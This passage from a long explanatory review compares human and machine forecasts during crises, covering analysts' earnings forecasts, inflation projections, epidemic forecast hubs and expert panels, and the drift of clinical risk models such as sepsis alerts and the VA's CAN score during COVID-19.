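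This design removes the doubt about timing in the Chinese study. In the United States, analysts beat the model in roughly 85% to 90% of the matched pairs, but this may be partly because the models were weak. Ye did not try to build the most accurate model possible, and when a model is retrained on only five years of data, the previous recession soon drops out of that data. By 2020, a model for the United States would have been trained only on the growth years of 2015–2019.

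The two drafts differ on where analysts have the greatest advantage. In the July draft it was in emerging markets, where public data are scarce and local knowledge is valuable, but in the November draft it was in countries with more open and reliable information, which analysts could supposedly interpret better than models. The second draft compares countries within the same year and leaves out longer-range forecasts, which could explain part of the difference. Its main results do not separate crises from normal times, so it does not confirm the pattern of an early lead that fades.

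It does include two rule changes. In 2018 a European law, MiFID II, required fund managers to pay for analysts' research separately from trading, which led brokers to cut back on research. Afterward the share of forecasts in which the model beat the analysts rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in the affected countries. Analysts had fewer resources to collect soft information, so the rise fits the idea that they owe part of their lead to it.

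The other change was the adoption of international accounting standards, which made companies' accounts easier to compare. The models' share of wins fell by about 19 percentage points, although more comparable accounts might have been expected to help them. Ye attributes the fall to analysts being better at interpreting the improved accounts. It may also reflect a concept shift, since the same line in a company's accounts could mean something different under the new standards, and the models had learned from accounts prepared under the old ones. If so, the models should have recovered within about five years, once the old accounts had dropped out of their training data. The average effect that Ye reports is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

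Models are also catching up. Between 2016 and 2022, the chance that an analyst beat the matched model fell by about half a percentage point a year. These models used tables of numbers, whereas a current language model could read much of what Ye counts as soft information, including local news and transcripts of earnings calls. In the July draft, Ye did not use language models to forecast because their training data might already contain the outcomes, and proposed using them only to measure the tone of company documents. The study's data end before the US tariff increases of April 2025, which would have been a good test of systems that can read the news.

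### Share prices and company revenues

Models do better against analysts on other targets. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built an "AI analyst" to predict share prices at the end of the year. It used economic data, company accounts and the text of company filings, but no analysts' forecasts. Between 2001 and 2016, it was more accurate than 53.7% of analysts' price forecasts. In an update for IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the researchers reported 54.5% for 2001–2018. An ordinary linear regression was more accurate than only 19.3% of analysts' forecasts.

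These averages are a reasonable baseline for normal conditions, although the period includes the 2008 crisis. Analysts were more likely to beat the AI when the company's industry was in distress. Cao and colleagues think this is because the AI cannot learn well from infrequent events. Distress in one industry is much more common than a national crisis, so the analysts' advantage may extend to fairly ordinary downturns.

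In this study, analysts narrowed the AI's lead after new data, such as satellite images of store parking lots, became available for the companies they covered. They did so partly by using AI themselves, as the improvement was concentrated among those whose employers had strong AI capabilities. A recent "human" forecast may therefore include a model's output, which makes it harder to tell whose performance is holding up in a crisis.

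Divo, Endress and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Company Fundamentals*, compared 24 models on the accounts of about 2,500 large companies. They had analysts' one-year-ahead revenue forecasts for most of these companies from 2013 to 2022. Models did better on most measures of error, but analysts did better on percentage error, which gives small companies as much weight as large ones. The researchers do not report this comparison separately for the pandemic.

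They do show that the pandemic raised errors for forecasts made as early as the second quarter of 2019, because these looked up to a year ahead. Errors also stayed high for some time after the shock, because retraining, the usual remedy for an outdated model, now relied on pandemic data that no longer described current conditions. Different models did best before, during and after the pandemic, much as in the Chinese study.

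Divo and colleagues, two of whom work for the investment firm that helped fund the study, also simulated portfolios of 50 stocks. A portfolio based on one model's forecasts of operating income finished about 10 percentage points ahead of a world stock index after roughly ten years. But it fell behind between the second quarter and the end of 2020.

Portfolios based on analysts' revenue forecasts did better than those based on the model's forecasts, and even better than those based on the actual future revenues. Returns are therefore a poor measure of forecasting accuracy, since prices also depend on what other investors believe. For the same reason, comparing the returns of human-run and algorithmic funds during a crisis is a poor way to tell which kind of fund forecasts more accurately.

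### A model that handled downturns better than people

Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*. They find that predictable mistakes, which they call "prestakes", are especially common among investors and analysts when markets are turbulent. Their algorithm, by contrast, made "abrupt course-corrections at critical junctures". An abrupt change in a model's forecasts can therefore be a sign that it is adapting well.

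*Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an algorithm that used thousands of economic series and measures of sentiment from about a million Wall Street Journal articles. It was trained on data from 1970 to 2005, then made forecasts through 2023 using only what investors could have known at each date. Its forecasts of corporate earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. It also predicted the negative stock returns of 2008 and 2022 better than surveys of investors and professional forecasters did.

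In the 2008 crisis, earnings fell by about a third at their worst, while analysts kept forecasting growth close to their usual 10% to 20%. They relied mainly on recent trends. The algorithm gave weight to signs of credit risk, government bond markets and surprises in Federal Reserve policy, all of which had moved sharply before earnings fell. It still reacted somewhat late to the major turning points.

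The algorithm succeeded partly because it began with the survey forecast and departed from it only after finding a change that had improved accuracy in recent tests. This made it closer to a correction of human forecasts than to an independent forecast. Ye's models did not have a survey forecast to start from.

The two results may also be compatible because Ye scored forecasts for individual companies, while Bianchi and colleagues looked at corporate earnings as a whole. Suppose that analysts misjudge each company's earnings by 10 points for reasons specific to it, and are all another 15 points too optimistic because they missed a recession. A model misjudges each company by 20 points and the effect of the recession by 5. The typical total error for one company is then √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points, for the analysts and about 21 for the model. Across 100 companies, however, the company-specific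 errors mostly cancel, which leaves the analysts about 15 points too high on average and the model off by only about 5.

### Economists and the inflation of 2021–2022

Professional economists can also adapt too slowly to an economy-wide shock. In December 2020 the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected US inflation of 1.8% for 2021, but it exceeded 5%. A year later the median projection for 2022 was 2.6%, and inflation again exceeded 5%. Repeating the previous year's rate as the forecast would also have missed the first rise, but for 2022 it would have been within about one percentage point, while the policymakers were off by about three.

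The policymakers had better information than past data could provide. They knew about the reopening of the economy, the government's spending and the shortages of goods, but many misinterpreted this soft information and expected the rise in prices to be temporary. These figures do not show that a machine-learning model would have done better, since one trained on the preceding decades would have learned mostly from years of low inflation.

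In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022) compared survey forecasts with a machine-learning benchmark. They found that even professional forecasters gave too much weight to their own judgment relative to public data, and that their forecasts of inflation and GDP growth swung widely between optimism and pessimism. The kind of judgment that was valuable during China's lockdowns can make forecasts worse when forecasters rely on it all the time.

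The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stopped publishing its model's running estimate of US growth in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data so volatile, and it resumed two years later. Other forecasters adjusted their models and kept using them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe one team that left the pandemic months out of the data used to fit its model, because those months changed the forecasts so much. Another team corrected its model's forecasts in 2020 using a method based on earlier errors.

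Each of these choices depended on whether the economists judged the pandemic to be a temporary disturbance or a lasting change. Leaving out the unusual months makes sense if the old relations will return, but it delays learning the new ones if they will not. A few months of data were not enough for the model to distinguish the two cases, so the economists had to decide, and their record on inflation shows that they could mistake a lasting change for a temporary one.

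## Epidemics: human judgement and computational forecasts

The economic studies mostly scored single-number forecasts. Epidemic forecasters also give uncertainty intervals, every week and for many places. Their records show both how far their central forecasts missed and whether their intervals widened enough when conditions changed. During COVID-19, researchers and health agencies in the United States and Europe collected these forecasts in public databases called forecast hubs. Each hub also combined its teams' forecasts into an ensemble.

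### How people and models made their forecasts

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths through a website. It showed past figures and a default forecast that repeated the latest figure. Participants moved the middle of the forecast up or down and widened or narrowed its range. They could use any information, including other people's models. The researchers averaged the results into a single crowd forecast.

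The hubs' computational models included statistical models, which extend patterns in past counts; mechanistic models, which represent how an infection passes from person to person; and machine-learning models, which learn relationships from case counts and other data, such as how much people are traveling.

Bosse and colleagues also built two partly mechanistic models. One, the renewal model, estimates the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, and assumes that it will stay the same. Suppose that R is 1.3 and each round of infection takes a week. Starting from 1,000 infections this week, the model predicts 1,300 next week and 1,690 the week after. If a lockdown begins today and cuts R to 0.8, the true figures will be 800 and 640.

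These studies can't cleanly separate people from AI, because both kinds of forecast mix human judgement with modelling. Researchers choose a model's assumptions and often change them when the output looks implausible. Bosse and colleagues tried to interfere with their models as little as possible, but still changed how the renewal model handled R in November 2020, to make its estimates more stable. Human forecasters also drew on models. On a panel of US experts in early 2020, the median member reported relying about 75% on models and experience and 25% on intuition.

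### Germany and Poland in the second wave

The German and Polish study ran for 21 weeks from October 2020. The table shows weighted interval scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of an ensemble of the hub's other models. A figure below 1 means the forecasts did better than the ensemble.

| Forecaster | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
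| Convolution model (deaths only) | – | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of other models | 1 | 1 |

The crowd did better than the ensemble on cases and worse on deaths. Its advantage on cases came partly from avoiding very large errors, which strongly affected the average scores.

None of the forecasts predicted the peak in German cases in November 2020. The renewal model overshot it the most because it projected the recent exponential growth forward. The crowd's forecasts were the first to adapt to the new trend, and the ensemble's were the last. The crowd's forecasts were also the quickest to adapt in Poland. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the human forecasters may have known about Germany's partial lockdown, announced on November 2, and the stricter testing criteria introduced on November 11. Stricter criteria reduce the number of reported cases even if the number of infections stays the same. The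 renewal model had no input that described either change.

The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Participants would have had better coverage if they had kept the website's default width, which was wider. The models' intervals were also too narrow, but less so.

Both sides of the comparison were small. Only 32 people took part, most of them once, and a typical crowd forecast combined six people's answers. The only two who took part every week were study authors. The ensemble contained about five models on average.

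### Why people may do better on cases than on deaths

Deaths are easier to calculate from available information. Suppose 10,000 people test positive this week and 2% of them will die, mostly in about three weeks. A model given the delay and the death rate can predict about 200 deaths around then. People may know that deaths follow cases but find it hard to work out the timing and the number in their heads.

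The convolution model in the German and Polish study makes this calculation. It predicted deaths slightly better than the crowd two weeks ahead but worse at three and four weeks, when deaths depend more on people who have not yet tested positive when the forecast is made. For those weeks the model needed a forecast of cases, which it took from the renewal model.

Ordinary health data provide no comparable early signal for cases. Case numbers depend on how people behave and what governments decide, and human forecasters can learn about both from the news. But this knowledge does not always give them an advantage when a disease is new. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research in which people beat computer models at forecasting two US flu seasons but did slightly worse on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then largely unknown in the Americas.

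*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, did not clearly replicate the pattern. Ninety people made forecasts over 13 weeks from May to August 2021. Some forecast cases and deaths directly, as in the first study. Others forecast R, and a program converted their answers into cases and deaths. The table again shows scores for two-week-ahead forecasts relative to a model ensemble.

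| Human forecasts | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Direct and R forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

On the ordinary scale, the direct forecasts did slightly worse than the ensemble on cases and better on deaths, the reverse of the German and Polish result. The log scale measures errors as proportions. A forecast of 50,000 cases when there are 100,000 and a forecast of 250,000 when there are 200,000 are both off by 50,000, but the first error is about three times as large on the log scale because the forecast was wrong by a factor of 2 instead of 1.25. The crowd tended to predict more cases than the ensemble did, which helped while cases were rising and hurt around the July peak, when the numbers were largest.

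The crowd therefore had no advantage at this turning point, unlike in Germany. The news may have been misleading this time. England's last restrictions ended on July 19, two days after cases peaked, so a well-informed person had good reason to expect more cases.

The relation between cases and deaths was changing as well. Vaccination was making severe illness less common, and infections had probably shifted toward younger people. After the peak in cases, the crowd and the models all predicted that deaths would fall, but deaths kept rising slowly. This looks like a concept shift that caused errors in both the human and the model forecasts.

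The UK results are weak evidence for either side. The people who wrote the study also made 22% of the human forecasts. The ensemble included the crowd's combined forecast as one of its nine or ten members, which would make the ensemble's and the crowd's scores more alike.

### Experts and models in an Ebola outbreak

The participants in those studies were a mix of specialists and volunteers. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who worked on Ebola. In about half of the interviews, the person was in the affected area or had just left it. The outbreak was in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the forecasts covered November 2019 to March 2020.

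In each interview, the expert distributed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, over possible numbers of cases in a local health zone during the next month. The researchers compared 15 experts with two models that they refitted each month to the previous 60 days of cases. In the "gravity" model, infection spreads more easily between zones that are populous and close together. In the other model, infection spreads only between neighboring zones.

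The experts' average forecast and the models had similar Brier scores overall, but the experts tended to overestimate the chance of two or more cases in a zone and to underestimate the chance of 20 or more. For example, they gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, when it had none, and gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases in January, when it had 22. The models had no consistent bias and were somewhat better at ranking zones by risk.

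The experts and the models differed most when the outbreak stopped. No zone had any cases in March 2020. Most experts had expected very few, but the models did badly, probably because they were fitted to two months of data from when the virus was still spreading. A model that uses only recent data can still adapt too slowly when conditions change within the period those data cover.

Experts also did better than the models in zones outside the main list, which they could add if they thought them at risk. However, only two of these zones, Butembo and Katwa, reached the two-case threshold, both in December, and only two of the ten experts interviewed had named them.

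Some experts were at a disadvantage because they gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to the day before. But some experts may have seen the models' results on a public dashboard. The study began when the outbreak was already declining, so it provides no evidence about whether experts or models would have recognized its start sooner.

### How models' intervals failed during surges

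The largest test of models on rising case numbers is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). It evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. About 9.4 million were for individual counties.

Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published the hub's ensemble forecasts of cases since August 2020, but stopped in December 2021 because of these repeated failures. In the last set it published, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places, even for forecasts made one week ahead.

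Small errors in a growth rate quickly become large errors in the number of cases. A team that expects 1,000 weekly cases to grow by 20% a week will predict about 2,100 in four weeks. If cases instead grow by 60% a week, there will be about 6,600. The models tended to predict too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period.

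Only seven teams' state forecasts beat a naive rule that repeated the latest number of cases and based its prediction intervals on the size of past changes. The rule never predicted growth, but it did better than most teams even while cases were rising, because its intervals were wider. Many teams would therefore have scored better with wider intervals, even with the same central forecasts.

As with record-breaking weather, looking only at growth phases can make forecasts seem worse than they are. But this cannot fully explain the failures in case forecasts, because most teams' intervals covered far less than 95% of outcomes over the whole period, and the worst team's covered only 23%.

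Forecasts of deaths held up better. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the US ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths covered 90% of outcomes between April 2020 and October 2021. Nearly all the individual models used case counts as an input. Coverage still fell below 80% in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida.

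The most accurate forecasts of US cases came from a team that combined three machine-learning models. Each week, its members weighted the models by hand, based on their performance the week before. The team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether this success came from machine learning, human judgment or the combination. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

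### How quickly models recover after a turning point

Models differ in how quickly they adapt when researchers keep refitting them. In *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three models on weekly COVID-19 cases in Ontario, refitting each as one to four weeks of data arrived after a peak or a low point. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends recent trends, adapted quickly. Random forests and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, adapted more slowly, but their errors grew less at longer forecast horizons.

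Older data could also make forecasts worse, as in the ridge regression example. For a two-week forecast at the end of the study, both ARIMA and XGBoost had smaller errors when the researchers trained them only on data since March 2022 than when they also included earlier pandemic data. The difference was especially large for XGBoost. These tests used a single series of cases and did not measure uncertainty.

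### A human forecast during a rapid rise in flu

The US case evaluation had no human forecast for comparison, but a later flu study offers limited evidence. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of hospital admissions made for a CDC project. The 2022–23 season started unusually early. Weekly admissions passed 1,000 before October and reached 26,600 in early December.

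The project's ensemble did badly during this rise. In its worst weeks, its 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of places one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. The only entry that kept its coverage above 80% from October to January was based on human judgment.

The full evaluation excludes that entry because it provided less than 75% of the requested forecasts, so it may have covered fewer or easier places than the models did. Mathis and colleagues do not report its weighted interval score, so the good coverage could have come from very wide intervals. The result fits the idea that people allow for an unusual season more than models do, but the overconfident crowd in Germany and Poland is evidence against it.

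### Newer AI systems

Epidemic forecasting now uses language models in several ways. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that writes forecasting programs. The researchers compared its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season with those that teams had submitted to the US hub. Because they did this after the season, they may have used corrected figures that no team had at the time, a weakness of other backtests. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) addresses this problem.

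A language model can also supply the changes in behavior that most of the older models left out. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini represents how people respond to the state of the epidemic, including hospital admissions. For forecasts, the researchers kept government policies fixed from the day of the forecast. The model could therefore account for people becoming more careful as hospitals filled up, but not for a lockdown already announced for the following week.

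### What experts predicted in early 2020

Models had little data to learn from in the first months of COVID-19, so expert judgment mattered most. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about the situation at the end of the year, giving for each a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

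| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts' ranges containing it | Public's ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

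The last three outcomes are estimates. The experts did much better than the public, even compared with only those who were good with numbers. But a well-calibrated group would have had about 75% in the fifth column, so the experts were clearly overconfident, as people often are in other fields.

A panel of US experts seems to have done far better. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 surveys of infectious disease modelers between February and May 2020, with about 19 taking part each time. Five of the surveys asked how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The outcome, 336,802, fell within the panel's 90% interval in the first four of these surveys and within its 80% interval in the fifth.

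The panel also recognized the scale of the pandemic early. In mid-March, when the country had fewer than 100 deaths, it gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000. In late March, a computational model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts did well here, but the comparison covers only one model and one outcome.

### How pooling may explain the difference

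The UK figures describe each expert's own range, while the US intervals come from a linear pool, which averages all the experts' probabilities for every possible outcome. With E experts, the pooled probability of outcome x is

f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E

Suppose four experts forecast a number of deaths that turns out to be 75,000. Each spreads their probability evenly over a different range. The ranges are 10,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 50,000, 50,000 to 70,000, and 70,000 to 90,000.

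| Forecast | 75% interval | Contains 75,000? |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 12,500–27,500 | No |
| Second expert | 32,500–47,500 | No |
| Third expert | 52,500–67,500 | No |
| Fourth expert | 72,500–87,500 | Yes |
| Linear pool | 20,000–80,000 | Yes |
| Average of the four intervals' endpoints | 42,500–57,500 | No |

Only one expert in four is right, but the pool's interval contains the outcome because it reflects the experts' disagreement as well as their individual uncertainty. In general, the variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. A group of overconfident people can therefore produce a well-calibrated forecast if they are overconfident about different answers.

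The last row shows that it matters how forecasts are combined. Averaging the endpoints of experts' intervals produces an interval no wider than a typical expert's, however much the experts disagree. Bosse and colleagues combined their German and Polish forecasts this way, which probably explains some of the crowd's poor coverage. The US hub's ensemble took the median of the models' forecasts at each probability level, so disagreement between models did not automatically widen its intervals either.

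McAndrew and Reich found that individual experts on their panel were much less reliable than the panel's combined forecast. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of the coming week's cases was worse than a benchmark that spread probability evenly over the range of the experts' answers. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not help much, because different people did well from one survey to the next.

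Pooling would probably have helped the UK experts too. Recchia and colleagues combined the experts' answers into a linear pool and scored it with a measure that, for a single-number forecast, equals its error. The pool scored about 24,000 for UK deaths, while the median expert's estimate was off by about 45,000. The researchers do not report whether the pool's 75% intervals contained the outcomes.

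Other differences between the surveys may also have mattered. The US experts all modeled infectious disease, and from March they received weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts. The UK experts answered once, and they gave a single best estimate before their range, which tends to keep people's ranges too close to that estimate. The US record of five successes out of five is also less impressive than it looks, because all five surveys asked about the same number. If the year had turned out very differently, all five intervals could have missed.

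The US panel's median forecasts of the next week's cases were about 51% too low on average in the first four surveys. All 13 of its 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the outcome, though McAndrew and Reich say they were perhaps too broad. Some of its narrower intervals missed. Recchia and colleagues report that in mid-March the panel's published 80% interval for cases by March 22 had an upper limit of 24,180, but there were 33,404 cases. For March 29, the upper limit was 81,500, and there were 139,061 cases.

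Wide intervals can also be of little use for planning. In early May, the panel's 80% interval for deaths in 2020 ran from 118,000 to 1.2 million, while forecasters on the public website Metaculus gave a range of 120,000 to 460,000. Both ranges contained the outcome, but the narrower one would have been much more useful to a hospital deciding how many patients to prepare for.

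## Clinical prediction models during COVID-19

Hospitals also use models to predict what will happen to individual patients. Most of the models studied during COVID-19 used electronic health records and were not updated as the pandemic changed both the patients in those records and the care they received. The evidence on how the models' performance changed is fairly good, but few studies measured how well doctors and nurses did over the same months.

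### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan's hospital paused comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that the Michigan hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, and that many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6.

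Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
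| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

At first, the share of patients setting off alerts rose only because the hospitals had fewer patients. They had canceled planned operations, and the patients who no longer came were healthier than average. Even if none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the patients present in the third week. Their absence therefore explains at most the rise from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 410 additional alerts a day.

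Those additional alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so a good model should have produced more alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts "spurious" but gives no figures on their accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversaw the model, co-wrote both that letter and the later count of alerts, which is more cautiously worded. He told Piatek that sicker patients and a decline in the model's performance could both have contributed to the increase.

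Data on which patients developed sepsis might not fully show whether the alerts were useful. COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, but many hospitals designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. Even correct alerts are a burden when there are too many, and Singh said nurses at Michigan found the number untenable. The pause is good evidence that the model had become less useful to the staff, but not that its predictions had become less accurate.

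The model may have had little accuracy to lose. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. This suggests that its scores partly reflected the care doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis. If so, a new disease that led doctors to order more tests could have raised patients' scores even if their risk of sepsis was the same. Neither Michigan study tests this explanation for 2020.

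The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Many copies of one model therefore changed their output within the same few weeks. The argument about algorithmic monoculture predicts such simultaneous changes, whether or not the alerts were wrong.

### A risk score for millions of veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a much larger system, the Care Assessment Needs score, to identify patients who may need extra care. It is a logistic regression that estimates a person's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one frozen version, fitted to 2016 data, to more than 5 million veterans a year. They took each veteran's December score and checked the outcome the following March.

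The score ranks veterans against one another, and the main test treated the top tenth as high-risk. In the table, sensitivity is the share of veterans with the outcome whom the score flagged as high-risk, and the false positive rate is the share of those without it whom the score flagged. Some of the figures come from the study's counts of correct and incorrect flags.

| Date of score | Veterans with the outcome | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
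|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.76% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| December 2017 | 3.88% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| December 2018 | 3.89% | 47% | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.13% | 50% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 2.97% | 48% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift over the first three years. Positive predictive value then fell, and by the last year the score was wrongly flagging about 18,000 more veterans than it would have at the first year's false positive rate.

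Most of this decline came from the outcome becoming rarer, not from a loss of skill. The size of the effect follows from the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Out of 10,000 veterans in the first year, 376 had the outcome. The score correctly flagged 182 of them and wrongly flagged 817 others. In the last year, 297 had the outcome. With the first year's sensitivity of 48.4% and false positive rate of 8.49%, the score would have correctly flagged 144 of them and wrongly flagged 824 others. Its positive predictive value would then have been 144 / 968, or about 14.9%. The change in prevalence alone therefore accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4-point drop.

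Most of the remaining gap also comes from how the score works. It always flags the top tenth of veterans, and those 968 flags are fewer than a tenth of 10,000. If the other 31 or so flags all go to veterans without the outcome, the value falls to about 14.4%, almost the same as the observed 14.3%. A doctor who had to name the riskiest tenth of patients each year would have shown nearly the same decline, even if their judgment had stayed just as good.

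The score's AUROC was stable, but Kolla and colleagues found that its probabilities no longer matched outcomes among the patients at highest risk. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and the last year, while the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. This mismatch matters to people who read the score as a probability, but much less to those who use it only to decide whom to call first.

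The pandemic also can't explain the whole decline. Positive predictive value fell most between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The researchers measured outcomes for the December 2019 scores over 13 weeks ending in March 2020, and American lockdowns affected only about the last two. If hospital admissions and deaths had halved in those two weeks, the total would have been about 8% lower, but the outcome rate fell by about 20%. Kolla and colleagues list better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons an outcome can become rarer, but they do not identify the cause in this case. Their comparison of the periods before and during the pandemic does not include this drop in either period.

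Nineteen of the model's inputs had also shifted noticeably, most of them measures of how patients used care, such as office visits, telehealth and hospital stays. But retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline. That is what one would expect if the main cause was that fewer veterans had the outcome.

### Predicting deaths after surgery

The Veterans study measured performance once a year, so it could not show a brief failure. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the first wave at a hospital in Munich. They trained two models, one using boosted trees and the other a neural network, to predict from information available before surgery whether a patient would die in the hospital. The training data came from operations between June 2014 and March 2020.

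The researchers reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The second measure is roughly the average precision, or positive predictive value, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to loose. Random guessing would score about 0.01 on this measure because about 1% of patients died.

| Period | AUROC, trees | AUROC, neural network | Precision-recall area, trees | Precision-recall area, neural network |
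|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Second wave | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.177 | 0.193 |
| After the second wave | 0.944 | 0.899 | 0.118 | 0.145 |

AUROC barely changed, while average precision fell by half or more and then recovered without retraining. A likely reason for the fall is that the hospital postponed many routine operations. The remaining patients were older and sicker, and more of them were emergencies, so more of the survivors resembled patients who died. The death rate can't explain the fall, because it was slightly higher in the first wave than before, and a higher rate tends to raise average precision.

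At the threshold the researchers chose, the tree-based model's performance changed less than its precision-recall area suggests. In the first wave, the model flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3% before the pandemic, but it also flagged a slightly larger share of the patients who died than before. The positive predictive value, or the share of flagged patients who died, works out to about 7.6% before the pandemic and 6.7% during the first wave. The larger losses must have been at stricter thresholds, where the model flags only the few patients it ranks as most likely to die.

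The sample also included very few deaths, only 22 among the 2,251 patients in the first wave. The 95% confidence interval for the tree-based model's AUROC ran from 0.871 to 0.957, which includes its AUROC from before the pandemic.

A second study at the same hospital, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), tested many more models on the first wave. It used software that automatically built 269 models from data up to the end of 2019. Between January–March and April–May 2020, the models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and their average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The researchers tried giving older data less weight, training only on the latest six months, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these methods prevented the decline.

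The number of models makes this result look stronger than it is. All of them were tested on the same 22 deaths, and the significance tests compared the models with one another, not across new groups of patients. The precision-recall area also varied a lot in ordinary times. It averaged 0.12 in a larger set of cases from before 2020, so the first quarter of 2020 may have been an unusually high baseline. Measured from 0.12, the decline to 0.07 is about 40% rather than 70%.

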